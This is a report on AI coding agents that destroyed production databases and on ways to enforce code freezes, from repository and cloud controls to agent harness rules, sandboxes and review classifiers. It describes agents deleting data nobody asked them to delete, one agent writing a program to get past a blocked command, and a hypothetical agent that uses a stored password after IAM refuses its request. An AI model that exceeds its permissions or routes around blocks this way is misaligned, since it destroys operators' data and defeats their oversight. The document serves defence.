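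All 22 tables lost their contents, and two disappeared entirely because the project's outdated record of past changes did not include them. The agent stopped, checked the damage and told the developer what it had done, which is better conduct than in many of the GitHub reports but came too late to save the data. The developer could restore only part of the personal project from backups. The only source is one person's post, and nobody appears to have confirmed it independently.

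### Whether an Amazon agent caused an outage

The Amazon case is harder to establish because the company and its employees describe it differently. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in mid-December 2025. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

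Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. In a response that The Stack quotes, Amazon said an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, which it called "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

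Amazon does not deny that Kiro made the change, but Gizmodo quotes the company as calling the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. The agent's part in the outage is reasonably well established, and the dispute is over whether to call it the cause. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds, from the same Financial Times report, that the tools had an operator's permissions and that nobody had to review their changes. This supports Amazon's point about access, but it also means Amazon had let an agent work on production without a second check.

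The Financial Times reported a second outage involving AI, and Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the denial concerned only which part of the company had the problem.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026, when outages hit Amazon's shopping site and app. Nolan reports that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. The deletion suggests that people inside the company disagreed, but it doesn't show who is right, since it may have corrected an error.

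### Who is responsible

Amazon argued that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or with manual work. Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the error but pointed out that an agent did. The outage required both the permissions that let Kiro delete the environment and Kiro's choice to delete it, so Amazon can't clear the agent just by showing that the permissions were wrong.

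Amazon made Kiro, ran the infrastructure and employed the engineer. It also sells Kiro, which gives it a reason to prefer "user error" as the explanation. In the PocketOS incident, separate companies had these roles, and each can reasonably argue that another was more at fault.

Crane, the operator who put the agent to work, kept a token for his whole account where the agent could read it, and his newest backup outside Railway's system was apparently three months old. The Daily WTF, a site that collects programming blunders, criticises both Railway's powerful tokens and Crane's decision to store one with his code. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum raised the company's part in the loss, and a reply pointed to the key that Crane had left in a file. Crane's best answer is that he could not guard against a power he didn't know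 the token had. He had created it for managing domains, and nothing warned him that it could delete data. This answer is weaker for the backups, because Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume also deletes its backups.

Railway's website already waited 48 hours before deleting a volume, but its programming interface deleted it immediately. The company removed this difference within days of the incident. Railway's best defence is that the request was valid and it had no reliable way to tell that an agent had sent it. Customers' deployment scripts send such requests all the time, with nobody present to click on a warning, but a delay works even when nobody is present. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, Crane blames Railway more than Cursor. That seems fair for the size of the loss, because a delay would have made the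 deletion reversible whoever had requested it.

Cursor's software, unlike Railway's, was running the agent, so it could inspect the command first. Crane also quotes Cursor's documentation, which describes guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments, and argues that a vendor should deliver the protection it advertises. In Cursor's defence, the agent used `curl`, an ordinary program for sending web requests, and only a word inside the request showed that it would delete a volume. A tool vendor can't recognise every hosting company's dangerous requests. A blocked agent may also find another route. Grigorev told Rootly about a post describing how OpenAI's Codex, blocked from running a deletion command, wrote a short program that did the same thing. The story is secondhand, but it is plausible because the method is easy.

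Cursor's share of the responsibility is the hardest to judge because Crane does not say whether he had set the editor to run commands without his approval. If he had, he had turned off a check that Cursor offered. If Cursor was supposed to ask and didn't, the fault was in its software. Tom's Hardware found no statement from the company.

The case against Anthropic, which developed the model, is that nobody had asked the agent to delete anything or look for credentials, and a careful employee would have asked before doing either. Operators also can't list in advance everything an agent must not do, so they have to rely on the model for some judgement. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Anthropic either, but the company could reasonably argue that a model has only the information in its context. This model could not independently determine that a token for domains could delete databases,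 or that the volume held the only current copy of a business's records. Anthropic also does not decide which files and tools its customers give an agent.

That defence is stronger in the DataTalks.Club case. Claude had advised Grigorev to keep the two sites separate, and he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He accepts the blame, and Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* also attributes much of it to the wide permissions he had granted. Claude still made the decisive mistake when it proposed destroying everything on a list it had just replaced.

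Al Hasan and Biswas attributed responsibility for 15 of their incidents to either the model or the software around it, assigning nine to the model and six to the software. The sample is too small to generalise from, and the method leaves out the operator and the infrastructure provider, whose decisions were very important at PocketOS.

The operator must also declare any code freeze, because only the operator knows when it begins and what it covers. Anthropic, Cursor and Railway could not have respected a freeze that PocketOS had never declared to them. But the operator depends on these vendors to enforce a declared freeze, since a customer can't add a delay to Railway's API or repair Cursor's planning mode. Crane calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing", and wants vendors to build enforcement into their tokens and APIs.

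## How can repositories, pipelines and databases enforce a freeze?

A code change usually passes through several systems before it affects live data. An agent commits the change to a repository branch. A pipeline tests and deploys it, and the deployed software reads and writes a database, often hosted by a cloud provider. Each of these systems can block changes during a freeze, but only the changes that reach it.

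The examples in the table are widely used products. GitHub stores code, and GitLab both stores code and runs pipelines. Argo CD deploys software to Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. The cloud provider is AWS, and the database is PostgreSQL on Amazon RDS, AWS's managed database service.

| Control | What it can stop | Does it block by itself? | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
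| Locked branch (GitHub) | New commits to the branch, and its deletion | Yes | Repository administrators |
| Deploy freeze (GitLab) | Deployment jobs that test for the freeze | No, it only sets a variable | Maintainers, and anyone who can edit the pipeline file |
| Deny window (Argo CD) | Updates to the applications it matches | Yes | Anyone who can edit the window |
| Change calendar (AWS Systems Manager) | Automated procedures that check the calendar | No, it only reports "open" or "closed" | Anyone who can edit the calendar or the procedure |
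| Deny rule with dates (AWS IAM) | The requests to AWS that the rule lists | Yes | Anyone who can edit the rule |
| Deletion protection (Amazon RDS) | Deletion of a whole database server | Yes | Anyone who can modify the server's settings |
| Read-only role (PostgreSQL) | Commands that change data | Yes | Database administrators |

### Locking the branch

A locked branch is read-only. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, nobody can add commits to it or delete it. An agent can still work on other branches and open pull requests, but it can't merge them into the locked branch. The setting has no start or end date, so a person or a script has to turn it on when the freeze begins and off when it ends.

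By default, the lock doesn't apply to repository administrators or anyone whose role lets them bypass branch protection. GitHub has an option that applies it to them too, but administrators can still change or remove the rule, as Kertos' *Ensure admins are subject to branch protection rules* points out. An agent that uses its owner's account may therefore be able to unlock the branch.

A team that wants to let approved fixes through could instead use a required status check, a test that must pass before anyone can merge a change. The team could make the check fail during the freeze unless someone has approved the change. However, anyone with write access to the repository can normally set the result of any status check, so an agent with that access could mark its own change as passing. To prevent this, the team can configure GitHub to accept the result only from a particular app.

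Overlapping rules can also keep a branch lock from taking effect. GitHub applies only one branch protection rule to a branch at a time, and warns that it can be hard to know which one applies when several match. A team could add a lock and find that an older rule without one takes precedence. Even a working lock only stops new commits, so the pipeline can still deploy code that was on the branch before the freeze.

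### GitLab's freeze needs a test in the pipeline

A GitLab deploy freeze blocks a deployment only if the pipeline's rules check for the freeze. According to GitLab's *Releases*, a maintainer enters the start and end of the freeze, and during that period GitLab creates a variable called `CI_DEPLOY_FREEZE`. A deployment job that doesn't check the variable runs as usual, even though GitLab describes a freeze as a period when "no deployment can be executed".

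GitLab chose this design deliberately. *Set a deploy freeze in the UI*, the proposal for the feature, calls it opt-in and explains that a freeze has no effect until someone edits the pipeline file. A maintainer who only fills in the dates has therefore announced a freeze without enforcing it, even though the settings page appears to enforce it.

GitLab supplies a template with two tests. A rule stops the deployment job from starting automatically during a freeze, and a line of script makes the job fail if someone starts it by hand while the freeze variable is set.

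The script matters because GitLab evaluates the rule when it creates the pipeline. GitLab's *Move CI_DEPLOY_FREEZE variable calculation to pipeline* made GitLab set the variable at that point too, because the rules had been evaluated before the variable existed. This left a gap for pipelines that wait a long time between testing and production. In GitLab's *Dynamically apply deploy freezes to existing pipelines*, a user reported that engineers could still deploy manually during a freeze if the pipeline predated it, so a change merged on 19 December could go live on Christmas Eve.

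The template's script probably closes this gap. According to GitLab's documentation, someone can run the held job manually after the freeze. That would fail if the job kept the variable's old value, so GitLab presumably recalculates the value when the job starts. The documentation doesn't state this directly, but a team can check by creating a pipeline just before a short trial freeze and starting its deployment job during the freeze.

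A trial would also expose a wrong variable name. GitLab's *Set a deploy freeze from the API* describes a plan to create `CI_DEPLOY_FREEZE`, but its example rule tests `CI_ENVIRONMENT_FROZEN`. If a team copied that rule, the variable would be empty and the deployment would go through without a warning.

Maintainers can edit or delete a freeze, and anyone who can change the pipeline file can remove the test for it. GitLab suggests keeping that file in another project with stricter permissions. The agent can then have write access to the application's code but not to the rules for deploying it.

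A GitLab freeze covers one project, so a company with many projects has to set the same dates in each. GitLab's *CI/CD automation* (2024) calls this error-prone and offers a script that copies the dates to every project in a group. The script needs a token that can create and delete freezes throughout the group, so an agent that can read the token can lift the freeze in every project in the group.

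### Deny windows in Argo CD

Argo CD changes a running system to match a description of it in a repository, and calls each update a sync. Argo CD's *Sync Windows* explains how administrators can set a deny window, during which Argo CD refuses both automatic and manual syncs, so the pipeline doesn't have to check for a freeze. A training exercise in Puzzle's *Sync Windows* shows that a manual attempt produces an error that includes "Blocked by sync window".

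Argo CD also has allow windows, which work as change windows. If an application has an allow window, Argo CD syncs it only during that window. An active deny window overrides an active allow window.

If no window matches an application, Argo CD allows every sync, so a misspelled application name can leave the application unfrozen. A window can also cover more than intended. If it lists an application and a cluster (a group of machines that Kubernetes manages), it covers everything that matches either one, unless an administrator chooses a separate option that requires both to match.

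An administrator can allow manual syncs during an Argo CD deny window with a single command. This is convenient for repairs, but an agent with permission to edit the window could run the command too. The window also doesn't restrict commands sent directly to Kubernetes, so an agent with cluster credentials can change the running system without going through Argo CD.

### A calendar that other tools have to check

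AWS Systems Manager, a set of administration tools, includes a change calendar. One type of calendar is open except during scheduled events, and the other is closed except during them. Customers can connect the calendar to several Systems Manager tools, which then run when it is open and wait when it is closed.

A closed AWS calendar stops an automated procedure only if the procedure checks the calendar first, although AWS describes the calendar itself as blocking actions. AWS's *Adding Change Calendar dependencies to Automation runbooks* tells customers to add a step that requests the calendar's state and continues only if it is "open". A procedure without this step runs as usual while the calendar is closed, so the calendar, like GitLab's variable, is only a signal.

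The calendar is still useful because several tools can work from the same dates. According to AWS's *GetCalendarState*, a program can check the calendar's state now or at a future time. It can also check several calendars at once, and the result is "open" only if all of them are open. A team could therefore combine the company's holiday freeze with a freeze for its own product launch.

### A deny rule with dates

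AWS checks requests to manage its services against Identity and Access Management (IAM) policies. These policies can include dates, so a customer can have AWS refuse a request during a freeze, even if the program sending it doesn't check a calendar.

The example that AWS publishes allows an action from 1 April to 30 June 2020. A team should not simply copy it for a freeze, because a permission that expires has no effect on the same permission in another policy. The freeze needs an explicit deny. As AWS (2025) explains, AWS refuses a request if any applicable policy explicitly denies it, even if others allow it. The following adaptation denies two kinds of request from 20 December 2026 to 2 January 2027:

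```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": ["rds:DeleteDBInstance", "rds:ModifyDBInstance"],
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "DateGreaterThanEquals": {"aws:CurrentTime": "2026-12-20T00:00:00Z"},
      "DateLessThan": {"aws:CurrentTime": "2027-01-03T00:00:00Z"}
    }
  }]
}
```

The version line identifies the policy language and is unrelated to the freeze. The times are in UTC, so for a team in California the freeze begins at 4 p.m. on 19 December and ends at 4 p.m. on 2 January. AWS doesn't accept wildcards in these dates, so someone has to update the rule every year. The rule covers only the two actions it names, so AWS would still let the agent delete a snapshot (a saved copy of a database) if the agent's other permissions allow it.

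The first action in the rule deletes a database instance, which is a whole database server. The second changes the server's settings, including deletion protection. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, AWS blocks deletion while this protection is on, but anyone who can modify the instance can turn the protection off without an outage. If the rule omitted the second action, an agent with both permissions could turn off the protection and then immediately delete the server.

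Deletion protection stays on after the freeze, which makes it a useful second barrier. AWS turns it on by default for instances created through its website, where users must also type "delete me" before a deletion. AWS lists no such step for the command line, where one command can delete an instance, skip the final snapshot and delete the automatic backups. AWS may be able to recover a deleted instance for up to six days.

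### A deletion on Christmas Eve

Suppose a retailer applies this rule to the AWS role that its coding agent uses. A developer has asked the agent to clear out old test systems before the holiday. One database with a misleading name holds the shop's live orders.

1. On 20 December, the deny rule takes effect. The agent's usual permission to delete databases remains in another policy, but the deny overrides it.
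2. On 24 December, the agent asks AWS to delete the database. AWS checks the date against the rule and refuses.
3. The agent looks for another way to finish the task. In a settings file, it finds the database's address and a stored password.
4. It connects directly to PostgreSQL and sends `DELETE FROM orders;`, which removes every row from the table of orders.
5. PostgreSQL checks what the role behind the password may do. If the role can only read, PostgreSQL refuses the statement and the orders survive.

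The deny rule has no effect on the fourth step because the statement never goes through IAM. According to AWS's *Security in Amazon RDS*, IAM controls who can manage the database server, a firewall called a security group controls which machines can connect to it, and the database software controls who can log in. Deletion protection doesn't help either, because the statement empties a table without deleting the server.

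The security group could have stopped the agent earlier if it had accepted connections only from the shop's own servers. But developers sometimes add their own machines to the allowed list to investigate problems, and an agent running on one of those machines can then connect too. The retailer therefore still needs the read-only role.

According to PostgreSQL's *Predefined Roles*, members of the role `pg_read_all_data` can read every table, and members of a separate role, `pg_write_all_data`, can insert, update and delete rows. Adding the reading role to an account doesn't remove its existing write permissions. The account that created a table also normally owns it and can delete it. The retailer should therefore give the agent a new account that owns nothing and can only read.

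PostgreSQL also has a read-only setting that looks similar but is much weaker. While it is on, the database rejects commands that delete rows or whole tables. But a user can override the session's default for an individual transaction (a group of commands that succeed or fail together), as PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* explains. *default_transaction_read_only*, from the independent guide postgresqlco.nf, recommends the setting for preventing one's own accidents and warns that it is "not really a security setting". An agent that gets a read-only error could switch to a writable transaction as an ordinary debugging step.

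The freeze is harder to enforce if the stored password belongs to the shop's application. Customers keep ordering over Christmas, so the application must still be able to write to the database during the code freeze. PostgreSQL can't distinguish the agent from the application if both use the same password. If the application never needs to delete rows, the retailer could deny its role that permission, but the agent could still overwrite orders with wrong values. The retailer has to keep the application's password where the agent can't read it, and accept connections with that role only from the application's servers.

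### Narrow and short-lived credentials

A narrow credential permits only the actions a task needs, on only the systems involved. PocketOS lost its data partly because its token covered the owner's whole hosting account. AWS's *Security best practices for Amazon RDS* recommends creating a separate user for each person who manages databases, with the minimum permissions for the job. The same advice makes sense for an agent. If the agent has its own identity, the company can apply a freeze to it alone and see in the logs which requests it made.

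A copy of a short-lived credential left in a file soon stops working. AWS can issue temporary credentials for a role, and the program requesting them can add a session policy that narrows the role's permissions for that session. For example, before the agent starts its cleanup, a script could request one hour of access to only the test databases.

According to AWS, a policy attached to a resource can directly allow a particular session to perform an action even if the session policy leaves that action out. An explicit deny overrides that grant, which is another reason to write a freeze as a deny.

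A short token lifetime does little to stop an agent that acts at once. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a token that lasted an hour would have allowed the same damage unless it had expired before the agent found it. To protect a database during a December freeze, a role with narrow permissions is therefore more useful than a short token lifetime, although a team can use both.

Database passwords often last much longer than temporary cloud credentials. AWS recommends using its Secrets Manager service to replace these passwords automatically. If the retailer replaced its passwords on 20 December, the one in the old settings file would stop working. But existing connections would normally stay open, and an agent with permission to read from Secrets Manager could fetch the new password.

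AWS's *Amazon RDS security* describes another arrangement, in which customers map database users to IAM roles. An IAM deny could then also block new database connections. IAM would not check individual statements after login, so the database role would still have to be read-only.

### Keeping the freeze out of the agent's reach

A freeze is no stronger than an instruction for any identity that can lift it. An agent with permission to edit the Argo CD window or turn off deletion protection may well do so to finish its task.

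The simplest way to stop an agent from lifting a freeze is to put the rule where the agent's account has no authority to change it. In AWS, an organisation can set policies above its individual accounts. According to AWS, an explicit deny at that level overrides permissions in the user's own policies. An agent that can edit policies in its own account can't lift the deny unless it also has access to the organisation's policies.

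Even if an agent can't edit the freeze, it may be able to get around it by finding an administrator's password or switching to a role that the freeze doesn't cover. It may also be able to use the pipeline, which usually has production credentials that the agent lacks. If the agent can edit the pipeline file, it can add a command and have the pipeline run it with those credentials.

GitLab can pass protected secrets only to pipelines on protected branches and tags. It can also keep production secrets on the machine that runs the jobs, where maintainers can't read them. These measures work only if the agent can't add unreviewed commits to a protected branch. The company therefore has to check both the agent's own permissions and what the agent can cause other systems to do.

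### Urgent security fixes and emergency exceptions

A freeze can leave a known security hole open while attackers are using it. The usual remedy is to allow emergency exceptions, as GitLab does during its hard locks. Approval is enough for work to begin if the freeze is only announced, but if software enforces it, the team must also build a way to let the fix through before the freeze starts.

In AWS, nobody can make an exception by adding a permission, because the deny rule would override it. The retailer can either exempt one emergency role when it writes the rule or edit the rule when an emergency happens. If someone edits the rule in a hurry and removes too much, everyone it covered can make changes again, including the agent.

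An emergency role needs its own conditions. One example AWS policy allows actions only between set dates and only by users who signed in with multifactor authentication, which requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. The retailer could adapt this policy to give an engineer access to one system for two hours on 24 December. An agent normally couldn't supply the phone code. But after the engineer signs in, an agent on the same computer may be able to use the resulting credentials, so the engineer should do emergency work on a computer with no agent.

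The exception may also release more than the security fix. When an engineer permits a manual sync in Argo CD, the sync normally brings the application up to date with its repository, including any other changes the team has merged since 20 December. The team can avoid this by locking the branch for the whole freeze and basing the fix on the last released version.

Somebody also has to decide whether a fix is urgent, and the people who can judge this may be on holiday. If the approver is too hard to reach, the vulnerability stays open. If engineers can choose a reason from a menu, as they could at Meta, many ordinary changes may go through as emergencies. An agent may be especially likely to call its change urgent if it has learned that urgent changes go through. The approver should therefore look at the change itself and the evidence of an attack rather than rely on the agent's description.

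### What an audit trail can show

Companies usually address concerns about misused exceptions by recording each exception. A useful record includes the change, the reason for it, who approved it, and when the exception ended. AWS's *RDS Database Stack* shows how an administrator in one managed AWS service submits a numbered request to change deletion protection. In the security-checking tool Prowler, *rds_instance_deletion_protection* also recommends requiring change control before anyone turns the protection off.

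Automatic logs can reveal changes that nobody requested. detection.fyi's *AWS RDS DB Instance or Cluster Deletion Protection Disabled* searches AWS activity logs for successful attempts to turn off deletion protection. The alert comes after the change, so an agent may delete the database before anyone reads the alert. The retailer could make the alert more useful by requiring a delay or a second approval before the deletion.

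AWS's activity logs record requests to manage its services, but they don't normally include each statement sent to PostgreSQL. In the Christmas Eve example, they would show the refused request but could omit the successful `DELETE` that followed. To record it reliably, the retailer would also have to turn on detailed logging in the database. If the agent and the developer share a password, even that log can't show which of them sent the statement. The retailer also needs backups that the agent can't delete, because logs can't restore the lost data.

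### The backlog when the freeze ends

Developers and agents can keep writing code during a freeze, so changes pile up. Teams usually release them gradually afterwards, in batches small enough to tell which change caused a problem. GitLab's engineers proposed letting a few deployments through during a hard lock for the same reason. Meta reduces the backlog by blocking only risky changes.

But if Argo CD syncs automatically, it can apply the whole backlog in the repository as soon as the deny window closes. In this example, the freeze ends at midnight UTC after Saturday, 2 January 2027, so two weeks of changes could go live early on Sunday, when few engineers are working. The retailer would do better to extend the freeze to Monday morning and keep automatic syncing off until someone has divided the changes into batches.

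A locked branch has a similar problem. GitHub can merge pull requests automatically once they meet every requirement, so several could merge soon after someone removes the lock. GitHub's merge queue tests each change together with those ahead of it, which catches some conflicts. But the tests can miss problems that appear under real traffic, and a large release can still be hard to diagnose even if every change passed.

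GitLab originally proposed skipping pipelines during a freeze and having people restart them manually afterwards. This lets the team control the order in which pipelines run, but someone can forget a change or restart an outdated pipeline.

Agents can make the backlog worse because they can keep working while reviewers are on holiday. A team could limit how many pull requests an agent may leave open, or have it only investigate problems until January. Either limit means the agent gets less done. Without one, reviewers may return to more changes than they can read carefully, and approve some without reading them.

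### Changes outside the pipeline

Freezes on branches and deployments don't stop engineers from changing production through a cloud provider's website, a command line or a direct database connection. The usual fix is to remove everyone's direct write access, so that changes can reach production only through the pipeline. This also prevents an agent from making direct changes with its developer's credentials.

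Few companies can remove direct access completely, because the pipeline may fail during an outage and engineers then need another way in. The retailer may also depend on outside services, such as a payment processor, whose settings can break its shop without any deployment. Its AWS rules don't apply to those services, so it has to restrict access to each one separately or accept that its freeze doesn't cover them.

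Repairs made outside the pipeline can cause a second failure. Suppose an engineer fixes a live setting by hand on 24 December but doesn't update the repository. When syncing resumes, Argo CD may restore the old setting and bring back the fault. The engineer should add the repair to the repository as part of the emergency exception. If the branch is locked, the repair can wait in a pull request, but someone has to merge it before turning automatic syncing back on.

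## How can the agent's own software enforce a freeze?

An agent's commands go through its harness before they reach a repository, cloud provider or database. The harness can therefore stop forbidden commands, even ones those systems would accept, such as those sent with a valid production password.

### One database command under two kinds of rule

Suppose the agent repairing the blank sales report finds that a table lacks a column. It asks to run this command, which uses PostgreSQL's command-line program, `psql`, to add one:

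```
psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c "ALTER TABLE sales ADD COLUMN region text"
```

`DATABASE_URL` points to production, and the team has declared a freeze until 3 January. If the agent is Claude Code, the team can write the freeze into the project's policy file, CLAUDE.md. As in Lemkin's session, the words can only influence what the model chooses to do. If the model issues the command anyway, the harness has no rule against it, so it runs the command, after an approval if the current settings require one, and the database adds the column.

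The team could instead add `Bash(psql *)` to the denied actions in Claude Code's settings. Bash is the tool that runs shell commands, and the asterisk stands for any text. The model can still request the command, but the outcome is different:

1. The harness first runs any hooks, which are custom checks that the team has installed. Anthropic lists this step ahead of the deny rules.
2. It compares the command with the deny rules and finds a match.
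3. It refuses, and the model receives the refusal as text. `psql` never starts, so the database receives nothing.

Anthropic describes these rules as enforced "by Claude Code, not by the model", so they still work if summarizing the context removes the freeze notice. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, they also apply in the mode that skips approval prompts.

This deny rule also stops the agent from using `psql` to read data. The team can't fix that with an allow rule for harmless queries, because a deny rule always takes precedence. As in AWS, someone must edit the rule itself to make an emergency exception.

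The rule also matches the text of a command. Claude Code checks each part of a combined command, but the same program started in another form may not match. Anthropic says such a rule covers the form the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

Companies can put deny rules in managed settings, which individual developers can't override. This matters because on a personal setup, an add-on the user has installed can approve an action that a deny rule would otherwise block.

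### Limits that don't depend on the command's wording

A sandbox restricts what a command can reach once it runs, so the harness doesn't have to recognise the command. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains how this works in the company's coding agent, Codex. The sandbox mode sets what commands can do, and a separate approval policy sets when Codex needs the user's approval. On a developer's machine, the operating system enforces the sandbox.

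By default, Codex's commands can write only to the current workspace and have no network access. Neither the `psql` command nor a script the agent wrote to make the same change could reach a production database on another machine unless someone approved network access.

If developers need the network, an administrator can limit access to listed destinations. The default sandbox also makes the project's Codex settings read-only, so the agent can't edit them from inside the sandbox. In the cloud version, Codex removes configured secrets before the agent starts work, so the agent wouldn't have a database password stored as one of those secrets.

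Claude Code also has a sandbox, which Anthropic recommends for restrictions that must not depend on a command's text. But a sandbox that blocks the network also blocks harmless queries, so developers have a reason to loosen it.

### Planning and read-only modes

Claude Code gained a plan mode in June 2025, and Replit promised a planning mode after the deletion the following month, according to Tessl's *AI Coding Assistants Learn Some Manners with Read-Only Mode* (2025). Tessl quotes a developer who used to add "Do not code, just make suggestions" to his prompts and found that this generally worked but produced inconsistent answers. The coding assistant Continue introduced a plan mode that limits the model to read-only tools. Its chat mode has no tools, and its agent mode has all of them.

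Claude Code's plan mode normally blocks edits to source files until the user approves a plan, but the agent can still run shell commands to explore the project. The block on edits doesn't cover shell commands such as `psql`. By default, a second model reviews these commands. If the user turns that review off, Claude Code asks for approval before running any command outside a built-in list of read-only ones.

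If the user has made the mode that bypasses permissions available in a terminal session, neither check applies and edits aren't blocked. Plan mode then relies largely on the model's compliance, although deny rules still work.

Approving a plan also ends plan mode, and the agent starts to build. A developer who approves a plan in December for January therefore starts the work during the freeze.

Codex's read-only mode uses the sandbox. The agent can inspect files and answer questions, but it needs approval to edit, run commands or use the network. If an administrator also sets a policy of never asking for approval, Codex can only read files. This comes closest to a complete freeze on one agent's work, because a hurried user has no prompt to accept.

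### Adding a start and end date

Neither Claude Code's permission rules nor Codex's sandbox modes appear to have a field for dates. A hook can supply them, because it is a program that the team writes. This example denies shell commands from 20 December 2026 to 2 January 2027, in UTC:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
today=$(date -u +%F)
if [[ "$today" > "2026-12-19" && "$today" < "2027-01-03" ]]; then
  echo '{"hookSpecificOutput": {
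    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
    "permissionDecision": "deny",
    "permissionDecisionReason": "Code freeze until 3 January"}}'
fi
```

The team would set Claude Code to run the script before each use of the Bash tool. Outside the freeze, the script prints nothing and the usual permission checks apply. During the freeze, it blocks every shell command, including harmless ones. A more useful version would examine the command and let the agent run tests.

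According to Anthropic, hooks also run when a sub-agent uses a tool, so the freeze covers a sub-agent that never received the notice. An administrator can install hooks that developers can't turn off. But a hook for Bash doesn't cover the agent's file-editing tools or a database tool connected through MCP (a standard for adding outside tools to agents), so the team has to list those tools too.

A hook could also look up the dates in a shared calendar, so the team wouldn't have to edit scripts. But if the hook reaches the calendar through an MCP tool and the tool returns an error, Claude Code lets the action continue, so a calendar outage could lift the freeze. The script above avoids this by using the computer's clock.

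A scheduled job could instead change an ordinary setting at the start and end of the freeze. *Running Codex safely* includes a managed list that lets OpenAI's staff use two sandbox modes, one read-only and one that can write to the workspace. A company with a similar list could remove the second mode on 20 December and restore it on 3 January.

| Control | What happens to the `psql` command | How it could follow the freeze dates |
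|---|---|---|
| Deny rule (Claude Code) | The harness refuses it if the text matches | A scheduled job adds and removes the rule |
| Hook (Claude Code) | The harness refuses it if the script says so | The script checks the date |
| Plan mode (Claude Code) | A second model or the user usually decides | The user switches the mode on and off |
| Read-only mode (Codex) | It needs approval, or can't run if approvals are off | A scheduled job changes the permitted modes |
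| Approval prompt (both) | It waits for the user | The user remembers the dates |

### How carefully people read approval prompts

An approval prompt protects a frozen database only if the user reads it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

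Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

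The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace these prompts by default. Still, the decline over a session fits the idea that people start to approve by habit. A forbidden change during a freeze might be even easier to miss than the commands in the experiment, because something like adding a column looks like ordinary work.

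People seem to read plans more closely than individual commands. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, although many of those rejections may have been about quality rather than safety. A team that wants a person to judge each exception to a freeze would probably do better to show that person one written plan than a long series of commands.

Many users have turned off at least some of the prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses them. About 5% of users of the command-line version have a rule that allows any shell command, and another 43% have rules nearly as broad. Even a prompt might not have saved the DataTalks.Club database, because Grigorev agreed with the agent's proposal.

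### A second model that reviews each action

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block an action. Most interactive sessions now start in this mode by default. By default, the classifier blocks production deployments and database migrations unless the user has clearly authorised them. It also blocks `terraform destroy`, the command that deleted the DataTalks.Club database.

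The classifier also treats limits that the user states in chat as a reason to block actions. If a developer writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier should block deployments until the developer lifts the limit, even if the agent decides that the review has happened. A freeze like Lemkin's would now go to both the agent and the classifier, which can block the agent's actions. But Claude Code doesn't store the limit as a rule. The classifier rereads the conversation each time, so the limit can disappear when the harness summarises the conversation. The classifier also receives the contents of CLAUDE.md, so a freeze notice is safer there than in chat. For "a hard guarantee", Anthropic recommends a deny rule.

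In the experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, the testers stopped six and missed the other 110.

The classifier did somewhat worse in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, missing 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. That error could easily occur during a freeze, when the conversation may contain an earlier approval for similar changes. The sample is small, but it comes from real work, and Anthropic's incident log includes attempted migrations of a production database. The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, so users are unlikely to get annoyed and turn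 it off.

Codex has a similar option. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer agent that takes the user's place when Codex asks to go beyond its sandbox. Actions inside the sandbox get no extra review. If the reviewer fails to produce a usable decision, the action doesn't run. A company can replace part of the reviewer's written policy, so it could add its freeze dates there. The freeze would then depend on the reviewer following an instruction, but it would no longer rely only on the agent doing the work.

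### Turning an instruction file into checks

Deny rules and hooks take effort to write, and many projects already have instruction files. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a system that converts such a file into programs that check the agent's work:

1. It splits the file into separate instructions and keeps the headings above each one. "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" therefore applies only to backend tests.
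2. A language model rewrites each instruction as a complete rule.
3. A model sorts the rules into types. Some concern commands, some concern how code looks, and others concern how parts of the project may depend on each other.
4. A coding agent writes a Python check for each rule that a program can test. Developers can read, edit or disable the checks before use.
5. While the agent works, a small program stands in for each monitored command. It runs the relevant checks and starts the real command only if they pass.

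If a check fails, the agent receives an error that names the rule, and it can try something else. Some rules require judgement about what the code is for, so another model assesses those and gives only a warning.

Sharma tested ContextCov on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems from 12 Python projects. The problems predate instruction files for agents, so Sharma had a model write one for each project from its existing documentation and settings. The agent ran on GPT-5.2. In one comparison arm, it received only the instruction file. In another, called reflection, Claude Opus 4.5 compared the agent's work with the file and commented. ContextCov and the reflection model could each give up to five rounds of feedback.

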